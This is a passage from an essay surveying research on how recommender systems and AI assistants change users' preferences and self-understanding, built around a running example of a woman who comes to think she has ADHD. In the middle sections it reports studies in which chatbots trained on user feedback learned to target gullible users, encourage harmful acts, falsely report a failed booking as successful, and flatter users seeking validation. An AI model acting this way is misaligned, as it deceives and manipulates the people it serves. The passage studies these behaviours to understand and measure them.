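In the simulation, the researchers could check the network's estimates because they had set the users' preferences themselves. A company sees only what people choose, which doesn't show whether Dana finishes an ADHD video out of interest or fear. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" only explain behaviour at a given moment and may miss what people want in the long term.

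The network can estimate preferences only because the researchers supplied the formula that links preferences to choices. They argue that some such assumption is nearly unavoidable. When they gave the network a moderately wrong version of β, its estimates remained close to the best possible, but larger errors in β made the estimates worse. A wrong formula also tended to predict choices less well, so a company could notice the problem. It could not do so if two formulas predicted choices equally well but implied different preferences. For example, a person may pick the top video out of habit, and a company whose formula ignores the order of the videos could mistake that habit for a preference. Real users can also leave without choosing anything from a slate, which the simulation does not allow.

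Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would ask how someone's preferences would change if she could see and take in everything available. Nobody can observe that, so they use a random feed, which at least removes the recommender's influence over the selection. But if TikTok had never existed, Dana wouldn't have spent her evenings watching random videos. She might have seen more of her sister or read magazines. The choice of baseline matters just as much when researchers study changes in self-understanding.

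Changes that happen without a recommender can also be bad. Someone who is becoming isolated may lose interest in other people, and the penalty would apply to a recommender that revived it. The researchers accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the penalty will discourage some harmless changes.

The simulation was also designed so that the system would gain from changing what users want. It is good evidence that a system can find such an incentive through training when one exists, and that a penalty can counteract it. It doesn't show how many real platforms have users who become easier to please when they change in a particular direction.

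### Whose preferences should count

The penalty in the 2022 model gives some weight to a user's old preferences, her new ones and those she might have had. Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask whether any such rule is right in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They describe a person's judgements with a reward function R_θ, where θ is her "cognitive state". This includes anything about her that affects how she would rate an action, such as her tastes, beliefs or mood. An AI system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

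In the paper's main example, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob at first rates doing nothing at 10 and exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each step, doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but repeated exposure scores higher over three (100 to 30).

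The researchers prove a more general result for cases with two possible cognitive states and a switch between them that can't be reversed. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, a system that adds up ratings as they occur will make the switch, provided it looks far enough ahead. Dana's example meets this condition if her new taste is permanent, because 50 minutes a night is more than 30.

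Adding one Bob's −100 to the other's 100 assumes that both use the same scale. If the converted Bob just gives more extreme ratings, the total means little. The two Bobs would still be in conflict, though, because they would choose different policies.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement they use. They invent two people to show where these objectives fail. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The other, a reader, enjoys clickbait for a moment and then loses faith in the recommendations.

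| Objective | Whose preferences judge the outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob, because he later approves |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step, because his original view never counts |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and pushes Derek into a life he hates |
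| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can still push Derek into poetry, and gives up on helping people improve on their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Often leaves doing nothing as the best option, and rules out helpful influence |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Serves clickbait, and can't plan ahead for the user's benefit |
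| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which set is correct, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, all of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last objective, ParetoUD, is the researchers' own and the most cautious. It rules out any policy that is worse than doing nothing by any of the user's sets of preferences, original or changed. From the remaining policies, it selects one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. In Bob's case only doing nothing remains, because the original Bob objects to any exposure. The same rule would stop a tutor from developing a child's taste for difficult books if the child would currently rather be left alone than take the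 lessons.

Making systems short-sighted isn't enough, as the clickbait example shows. A short-sighted system shows clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But while a longer horizon can reduce clickbait, it can also make it worthwhile for the system to influence users in other unwanted ways.

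One more example suggests why it would be hard to find a ninth objective that avoids all these problems. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 when tired and at 100 once energised, the same ratings as in Bob's case. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only these ratings must treat the two alike.

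A fuller description might distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Diana may have hired the trainer because she knew she would resist, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his politics. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't directly express people's preferences about how their preferences change, and that adding these could help, but they doubt that designers could ever record everything relevant. If Diana did hire the trainer for that reason, even a rough record of what people had agreed to would distinguish her from Bob, so the objection is stronger against formulas based only on ratings than against any attempt to set limits.

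The examples prove only that each objective can fail, not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help in ways most of us find acceptable when a friend's wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

### Assistants that learn from users' reactions

On this analysis, recommenders that use reinforcement learning are closest to real-time reward. The usual training of assistants is closer to final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

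*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when developers train a model directly on users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers then retrained the model on this feedback and repeated the process several times.

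In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot came to encourage them within a few rounds. When only 2% of users did, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

The chatbot could tell gameable users from other users because each conversation came with background on the user. This background implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that other users were independent. The targeting also appeared when the researchers used other differences between the two groups.

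Another setting in the same study is closer to Dana's evenings, because the chatbot could gain by changing what users wanted rather than by finding users who already rewarded bad advice. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the chatbot's later replies. Training taught the chatbot to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The chatbot was rewarded for a change it had helped cause one turn earlier. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, since it assumes that the harmful choice feels good and that users credit the chatbot for it.

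The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In a booking setting, though, this filtering stopped the chatbot from telling users that a failed booking had gone through, but the chatbot then learned to talk them out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no clear change in the harmful models, and none at all when only 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable.

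Williams and colleagues argue that these results matter even if only a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. This is persuasive for the therapy setting, because some people do like to hear that a bad idea is fine. The study is weaker evidence about long relationships with an assistant, because training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse than training on one or two turns.

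Later work suggests that targeting depends on whether the model can tell users apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to be empathetic, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. They varied the share of these users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half. They tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer is at fault.

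The original model sided with the writer in 34% of the posts where readers had found the writer at fault. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged, but each ten-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by three or four points for all writers. Asking for honesty hardly helped. Averaged over the training runs in which a quarter or half of users sought validation, the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault writers who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request.

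Training lowered the model's threshold for siding with people, but the model did not become worse at recognising who was at fault, as measured by d′, the measure of accuracy from signal detection theory. An awareness campaign can similarly lower people's threshold for seeing a disorder without improving their judgement. One benefit of the lower threshold was more support for writers whom readers had judged not at fault. The model sided with 61% of them before training and with 67–78% after training in which about a quarter of users were validation-seekers.

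When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model did learn to target users who wanted validation. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault users who had other goals. This fits the 2024 results, where the chatbot could read each user's background. When the goal was hidden, a user's opening message revealed little about what they wanted. An assistant with months of saved notes about Dana would have much more information to use, so memory could shift the risk from all users towards those most eager for agreement.

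Zhang and colleagues also tested six usable public models that other teams had trained for empathy. When writers whom Reddit readers had judged at fault asked for honesty, five of the six sided with them more often than the models they were built from did. Empathy training may explain the difference, but the models differed from their originals in several ways, and the researchers' advance prediction about two of them held for only one. The researchers' controlled experiments used small models and simulated users, and Reddit readers can be wrong about who is at fault.

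Neither study measured any change in a person. The incentive in Dana's example would work the same way for assistants only if agreement made people want more agreement. In the experiments on sycophancy and personal conflicts, people were more willing to return to the assistant that sided with them, but this doesn't show that their taste for agreement had grown. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a possible loop in which agreeable replies bring someone back, she reveals more about herself, and a system uses that information to narrow her choices. It presents this as a hypothesis and cautions that existing studies don't establish the whole loop.

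Companies could also steer preferences on purpose. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a personalised model might gradually move users towards commercially or politically useful wishes, which it calls "preference laundering". This would be harder to detect than open advertising because users would sincerely report getting what they asked for.

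### Experiments with real people's feeds

Real people's attitudes have proved harder to change than those of simulated users. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and varied how partisan its recommendations were. They detected no polarising effect on attitudes across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments are evidence against rapid changes in attitude but provide little evidence about the effects of months of use.

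Longer exposure produced a small effect in an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. They paid participants to use the assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study.

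Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. On one question, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching did not significantly change which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards one party than the other.

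These figures compare people by the feed the researchers assigned them. Roughly 85–89% complied, so the effect on those who actually used the algorithm was probably a little larger.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues plausibly suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is switched off. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic one followed conservative accounts at the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed. These continued follows could also explain why a large study during the 2020 US election found no detectable change in political attitudes when researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones.

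Some of the difference may instead come from who took part. The algorithmic feed was X's default, and only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. People who avoid the default may react differently from those who accept it. Platforms also differ in what they promote, so a result on X may not hold for Instagram or TikTok.

Changing the ranking within a feed can affect people too. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent experiment in which a browser extension moved posts up or down on X if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. This changed how people felt about the two parties, although Gauthier and colleagues had found no such effect when they compared whole feeds.

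None of these experiments tests whether a platform gains by changing its users. On X, engagement and conservative views rose together, but people may have stayed longer because the feed was livelier. The algorithm may also promote conservative posts for reasons unrelated to later changes in users' taste. A platform could test the incentive by giving some users a ranking trained on their next click and others a ranking trained on their activity over the next month, then offering everyone the same unranked choice of videos. If the second group chose differently, and that change in taste explained why they watched more, the incentive would be a likely explanation for the change.

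The measured political effects are far smaller than the shifts in the 2022 simulation, where users could end up with preferences nearly opposite to those they started with. The simulated users had flexible tastes and encountered nothing outside the feed, whereas the people on X also had jobs, families and other sources of news. But the experiment on X lasted only seven weeks, and many people use a platform for years. The effects might keep accumulating over that time or level off after the first few weeks, and only longer experiments could show which.

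## Measuring a change in self-understanding

To show that an assistant changed how Dana sees herself, researchers would need evidence that her self-understanding changed and that the assistant caused the change. They would also need to know whether the change lasted and affected how she lives. A full looping effect requires the category to change as well. Most experiments on assistants have looked for change within a single session, so they don't show whether it still matters a day later.

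A change can fade very quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. For the second dilemma, they either discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers had instructed the models not to recommend a decision or promote any values.

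People who had chatted came to put more weight on personal aims such as success, relative to tradition and other people's welfare, than people who had only read. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, but it was close to zero by the next dilemma in the same half-hour session. With only 50 people in each group, Rahman and colleagues could have missed a small remaining effect. If they had stopped measuring after the chat, they would not have seen that most of the effect disappeared.

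### Finding a baseline

Nobody can observe how Dana would have seen herself without the assistant, but researchers can randomly assign people like her to use it or not. They then compare the changes in the two groups:

effect = (assistant group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Suppose people rate how strongly they believe they have ADHD on a five-point scale. The average rises from 2.4 to 3.4 among those given the assistant, and from 2.4 to 2.8 among those not given it. The estimated effect of the assistant is 0.6 points, because 0.4 points of the rise would probably have happened anyway.

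Members of the comparison group may have watched ADHD videos for years, though, so the experiment estimates the effect of further exposure, not of growing up with these systems. The result also depends on what the comparison group does instead. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, with 21 days of word games. Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts used a random feed as one of its baselines. These comparisons measure different effects, and none shows what someone's life would have been like without the technology.

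People who choose to use an assistant may also respond differently from people who are told to use one. Before a 28-day trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked participants whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human, both or neither. Questions like this let researchers check whether the effect depends on wanting to use the assistant.

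Asking people what changed them is a poor substitute for a comparison group. In Yang and colleagues' study, some participants felt that the software's rewriting of their story was their own thinking. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's opinions of the assistant did not predict how much their values shifted.

### How questions change the people who answer them

Asking Dana every month whether she has ADHD could make her wonder if she does. Researchers call such effects "measurement reactivity". *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* cites randomised studies in which people who completed questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who did not.

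Questions can also change behaviour. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 43 randomised trials of this. An earlier meta-analysis, described in *Does involvement in a cohort study improve health and affect health inequalities?*, put the average effect at 0.09 standard deviations. This estimate may be too high, because the published trials showed signs of publication bias.

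An effect of 0.09 is small, but so are many of the effects that researchers hope to find. Comparing the two groups removes the influence of the questions if they affect both groups equally. It doesn't if the effect of the questions depends on having the assistant. For example, someone who has just answered twenty questions about losing things may ask the assistant what her answers mean, while someone in the comparison group has no assistant to ask. The researchers would then credit the assistant with a change that depended partly on their questionnaire.

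It helps to hide a study's purpose from its participants. Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and revealed only afterwards that it measured changes in values. They also divided a 57-item questionnaire into three sets so that nobody answered the same item twice, having first tested on another 100 people whether the sets gave similar results.

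### Response shift

A person whose self-understanding has changed may interpret the same question differently. Health researchers call this "response shift", a change in what someone's answers mean. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rates his pain at 8 out of 10 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he decides he should have rated the earlier pain at 6. His pain fell by three points according to his original answers, but by only one point on his new standard.

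The term "response shift" dates from 1979. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard and colleagues studied a course designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants said in interviews that the course had helped, but they rated themselves as more dogmatic after it than before. Howard's team suspected that the course had changed participants' idea of what counted as dogmatic.

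Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, distinguish three forms of response shift. Dana could show all of them:

| Form | What changes | How it might affect Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The standard behind a number | After watching people who have lost jobs through disorganisation, she rates her own at 4 instead of 6 |
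| Reprioritisation | How much each part of a concept matters | Missed deadlines come to count for more than an untidy flat when she judges how well she is coping |
| Reconceptualisation | What the concept includes | She used to see forgotten birthdays as thoughtlessness and now sees them as inattention |

One way to detect recalibration is the "then-test", in which people rate their earlier state again at the end of a study. A patient who has got used to severe fatigue during chemotherapy may rate her original tiredness lower than she did at the time. The difference between her two ratings of that original tiredness estimates how far her standard has moved.

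Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies that looked for response shift, and 130 of them detected some. But many studies ran dozens of tests, and only 16.3% of the 4,868 tests were positive. Where the researchers could calculate the size of a recalibration, which is a change in how people use the scale, the median was mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations. That is about as large as many of the label effects in experiments, so recalibration could hide a real effect or create a false one.

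Response shift also occurs in psychiatric treatment. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* (Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues, 2019) analysed questionnaires that 206 Dutch outpatients had completed about 19 weeks apart on average. The patients' overall distress had fallen, but their answers to some depression items also no longer related to their other answers as they had before. This could happen if, for example, a patient learned during therapy to see poor sleep as part of her depression. Carlier and colleagues found no recalibration, and they left open whether the other shifts were bias or an intended effect of therapy.

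That ambiguity is even greater in research on self-understanding. A cancer researcher who wants to know whether pain has fallen can treat a patient's new standard as a source of error. But if Dana has started to count forgotten birthdays as symptoms, her new interpretation of the item is part of the change under study, so removing it statistically would remove some of the effect. A comparison group doesn't solve the problem either, because the assistant may have caused the new interpretation.

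The then-test is also risky here. Someone who decides at 23 that she has always had ADHD may remember her schooldays differently, so if she now rates her past self differently, the cause could be a new standard or a revised memory. A better check is to have participants rate the same invented person at the start and the end. If a participant's ratings of both herself and the invented person change, she has probably changed her standard, but if only her ratings of herself change, she has probably changed her mind about herself.

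### What each instrument can establish

No single instrument covers every step from a system's output to a person's life.

| Instrument | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trait scales | How far someone's ratings of herself moved | How she explains the trait, and whether the items still mean the same to her |
| Tests of self-concept clarity | Whether she feels sure and consistent about who she is | What she believes about herself, and whether it is true |
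| Coded life narratives | How she explains her life and what part a label plays in it | Whether she would tell the same story for another purpose |
| Behaviour, such as seeking care | Whether anything changed outside the questionnaire | Why she acted |
| Audits with simulated users | How a system treats users who differ in one respect | Whether any person would change |
| Transcripts | What the user and the assistant wrote, and in what order | What the user did next, or would have thought otherwise |

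Trait scales are cheap to administer and can detect small changes. Li and colleagues used them to measure the distance between a user's ratings and GPT-4o's. They work best for simple questions. *Tailored to you* (2026) randomly assigned people to personalised or non-personalised chatbots for five sessions. Personalisation made no detectable difference to participants' general belief in their own capabilities. The estimated effects were −0.09 standard deviations for chatbots that remembered earlier sessions and 0.00 for chatbots that used survey answers. Every group used a chatbot, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of chatting itself.

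The usual test of self-concept clarity has 12 items, such as whether people feel sure who they are and whether their beliefs about themselves conflict. People answer it consistently, and *Self-concept clarity*, a review of the research, reports that low scores predict later problems such as depression. But a wrong diagnosis could raise a person's score as much as a correct one, because both would give them a clear story about themselves. The trait is also slow to change. *The Developmental Trajectory and Influencing Factors of Self-Concept Clarity in Chinese Adolescents* cites a meta-analysis in which the correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.75, about the same as for personality traits.

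Life narratives come closest to measuring self-understanding as a whole. *Life stories of patients with personality disorders before and after treatment* (Pol, Schug and colleagues, 2023) compared the stories that 34 patients wrote before and after months of intensive therapy. Two researchers divided the stories into 6,311 passages and agreed on codes for each. After therapy, patients wrote more about being able to change their own lives and about success at work and in society, changes that a trait questionnaire might not have detected.

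The reason for writing may explain part of the difference, though. Patients wrote the first story when applying for admission, when they had good reason to describe how badly things were going, and the second after treatment ended. There was also no control group. The 34 patients came from 121 consecutive admissions, so those who dropped out or got worse were probably underrepresented.

Raters don't always agree about narratives either. In *Can a Commercial Video Game Prevent Depression?*, participants wrote about five lines each on a high point, a low point and a turning point, though about a third had incomplete narrative data. Raters' agreement on how much control the writers seemed to have over their lives was only 0.58, where 1 is perfect. Longer training and clearer codes can help. In *Narratives About COVID Challenges in Mexican American Couples*, an expert trained raters who did not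 know participants' questionnaire scores, and agreement reached 0.70 for the same theme and 0.85 for emotional tone.

Language models could rate far more text than people can, but their agreement depends on the material. In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), agreement between two models was 0.76 on sections of AI-generated life stories. On transcripts of real conversations, agreement among three models was 0.48. Real people may be harder to interpret. Models can also agree because they make the same mistake, so researchers still need human ratings of the same text.

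Behaviour shows whether a new self-description has any consequences. Records of appointments, requests for allowances at work or changes in medication don't depend on how Dana interprets a scale. But she might book an assessment because she is convinced she has ADHD or because she wants to rule it out, so researchers also need to ask her why.

Audits help isolate what a system does, as in the experiments where bots watched different TikTok videos, but the simulated users need checking too. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology read a sample of simulated messages individually and judged how distressed and how delusional each seemed. This kind of check can show that a message expresses the intended state, but not whether a distressed person would write it or how they would react to the reply.

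Transcripts record real users and can show whether an idea came from the user or the assistant. Moore and colleagues collected logs from only 19 users, though some users' logs covered months. A company can look at far more conversations, but usually in less depth.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

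The researchers rated each conversation for its potential to lead to these outcomes.

| Potential for | What it means | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted belief | The assistant could lead the user to a false picture of reality | It confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information |
| Distorted value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance |
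| Distorted action | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve values | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: emotional attachment, dependence, vulnerability and treating the assistant as an authority. All seven scales used the ratings none, mild, moderate and severe.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the original set. Claude Opus 4.5 then followed detailed written instructions to rate them, and also summarised them. Software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could describe patterns without reading users' conversations.

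About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The potential for at least one distortion was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software.

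In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted belief, the most common mechanism was the assistant agreeing with what the user already thought. The beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, but they were also often about the user's own identity and abilities. In most of these conversations, the potential for distortion grew as they went on.

#### Why potential is not harm

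Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for harm with a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls prescriptions and knows more than the patient, so he could harm her, but many patients are not harmed. Transcripts also rarely reveal a user's values or what she does after closing the app. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone from one week to the next.

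Their instructions to the rating model include a case much like Dana's. A user describes distraction, procrastination and forgetfulness, and the assistant says several times that these are "definitely core ADHD symptoms" and that the user could well have ADHD. Under the instructions, this counts as moderate potential for distorted belief. The rating is based on the assistant's unwarranted confidence, so it would be the same whether or not the user had ADHD. It would be lower if the user kept objecting, but a user who disbelieved the reply without saying so would look the same as one who accepted it. A high rating is therefore a reason to investigate a conversation, but it does not measure whether the user's self-understanding changed.

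The researchers also searched for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written for them to send. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people seldom return to report regret. That is plausible, but some of the cases they found could be false positives, since a user who says she is leaving her husband may have decided to do so before she opened the app.

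#### How well the ratings held up

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the person exactly on 74% of them and came within one level on 96%. Coming within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "moderate" would pass it for every rating except "none".

A bigger difficulty is that severe cases are rare. A rate of 0.076% implies about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for distorted belief. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to just 1% of the other conversations that passed the filter, it would produce about 1,090 false cases, almost enough to account for the whole figure. The actual error rate is unknown, but a check on 50 conversations can't rule out 1%. In a separate test, the filter also caused errors in the other direction by removing about 12% of the conversations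 that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise. Their finding that severe cases are a small minority looks fairly reliable, but the exact fraction is much less so and may not apply to assistants with different users or training.

#### Users' approval

The researchers also used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, probably because many of them had said they regretted it.

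These ratings suggest that user approval is a poor way to detect distorted beliefs, since people who have accepted a distorted belief have no reason to complain. The ratings don't prove that users preferred the distortion. The same users might have liked a more careful reply better, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so relying on that reward model alone would not have removed the problem on these prompts.

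### A trial of labels

A randomised trial could test how what an assistant says affects its users. Researchers would recruit adults who, like Dana, have trouble concentrating but no diagnosis, and randomly assign them to one of three groups for three months.

- **Labels:** an assistant discusses their difficulties and names a disorder when their account suggests one, while explaining that it can't diagnose them.
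- **No labels:** the same model discusses the same difficulties at similar length and with similar warmth, but doesn't name a disorder. If users ask for a diagnosis, it refers them to a clinician.
- **No assistant:** participants play word games for the same amount of time.

Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the label, while comparing either with the third estimates the effect of having that assistant at all. Some people in the third group will use ChatGPT anyway. The researchers should record this but still analyse everyone in their randomly assigned group. Both assistants would direct anyone in danger to urgent help.

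The researchers would measure everyone at the start, after three months and after six. Participants would stop using the study's assistants at three months. The researchers would publish their plan beforehand and name one main outcome, so that they couldn't measure twenty things and report only the one that happened to change. That outcome would be how strongly participants attribute their difficulties to a disorder at six months, averaged over several questions.

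The researchers would also measure how the label affected people's lives. Participants would write a page on why they have trouble concentrating, and raters who didn't know which group each participant was in would code it. The researchers would also record symptoms, appointments and changes at work. They would have participants rate the same invented people each time to detect response shift. A random half of each group would skip the three-month questionnaire, so the researchers could check whether answering the questions had itself affected participants.

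At the end, clinicians who didn't know which group each participant was in would assess everyone for ADHD and other explanations, because the label could help people who have ADHD. If belief in having ADHD rose mainly among people who had it, the assistant would have helped them recognise it. The assistant would only have made people readier to believe they had ADHD if the belief rose equally among everyone else.

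In the Replika trial, researchers waited until the end to ask for permission to collect the chats, because people who expect someone to read their conversations may hold back.

#### How many people it would take

The label effects in Altmann and colleagues' experiments were around 0.2 standard deviations, so a trial should be able to detect an effect of that size. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately

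n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If d is 0.2, n is 392. If a quarter of participants drop out, the researchers must recruit 523 per group, or 1,569 in all. With 50 per group, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, this simple comparison would have about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

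The trial's design can greatly change the number of people needed per group. If people's answers at the start correlate at 0.5 with their answers at six months, adjusting for the first set reduces the number from 392 to 294. If the main outcome were instead a rating of narratives with a reliability of 0.58, the noise would raise it from 392 to about 676. If the assistant named a disorder for only half of its users, and the label affected nobody else, the average effect would fall to 0.1 and the trial would need 1,568 people per group, before allowing for dropout.

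### What would count against looping

Suppose the trial ends with 392 people in each group and finds no difference between the assistants with and without labels. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.14. This would be good evidence against an average effect of 0.2 among such users, but an effect of 0.1 would still be possible. A non-significant result from a small trial would be much weaker evidence because the confidence interval would be wider.

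In Hacking's account, some people embrace a label and others resist it, so their changes could cancel out in the average. The researchers should therefore also predict, before the study, that labels will spread people's answers further apart. If neither the average nor the spread differed, and participants' written explanations were also alike, it would be hard to argue that the labels had changed these people.

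A difference between the groups would establish only the first half of a loop, in which labels change how people describe themselves. To test whether those descriptions then change models, researchers could train two copies of a model on what participants wrote about themselves at six months, one for the group that received labels and one for the group that did not. They would then ask both copies to describe ADHD and judge the same new cases. Training two more copies on what the groups wrote before the trial would show how much the copies differ by chance. All the copies would learn only from participants' words, because the assistants' replies would expose the copies to the labels directly.

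If the copies trained on the later writing drew the boundary of ADHD in different places, in ways that matched how the labelled participants had changed, the experiment would have produced a complete loop. If people changed but the copies still judged new cases alike, the result would support labelling theory's older claim that labels change people, and count against looping in this setting. Even a complete loop in the laboratory would show only that looping can happen. Developers choose what their models learn from, and the loop would not be completed if a company never trained on such conversations.

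## Which influences count as manipulation

A trial could show that an assistant changed how Dana sees herself without showing that it manipulated her, since sisters and novels change people too. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. That range includes nagging, but it also includes dressing up for a date, which hardly anyone would call manipulation.

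Rival accounts draw the line in different places, and it is easiest to compare them on the same five cases:

- A feed fills up with ADHD videos because they hold Dana's attention. Nobody at the company chose the subject.
- An assistant agrees with Dana that she has ADHD because its training rewarded agreement. It would have agreed just as warmly if she had said she was only tired.
- An assistant tells Dana openly that it thinks her history fits ADHD. It sets out good evidence, including the evidence against, and would drop the suggestion if the facts changed.
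- An assistant has good grounds for suggesting ADHD, but its developers trained it to avoid distressing people. When Dana asks what could be wrong, it mentions only sleep and stress.
- A companion app tells Owen, a lonely man, that nobody else understands him. It does this whenever he mentions seeing friends.

### Influence that stays hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it if she tried. The weaknesses may be common to most people, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or particular to her, such as a fear that something is wrong with her.

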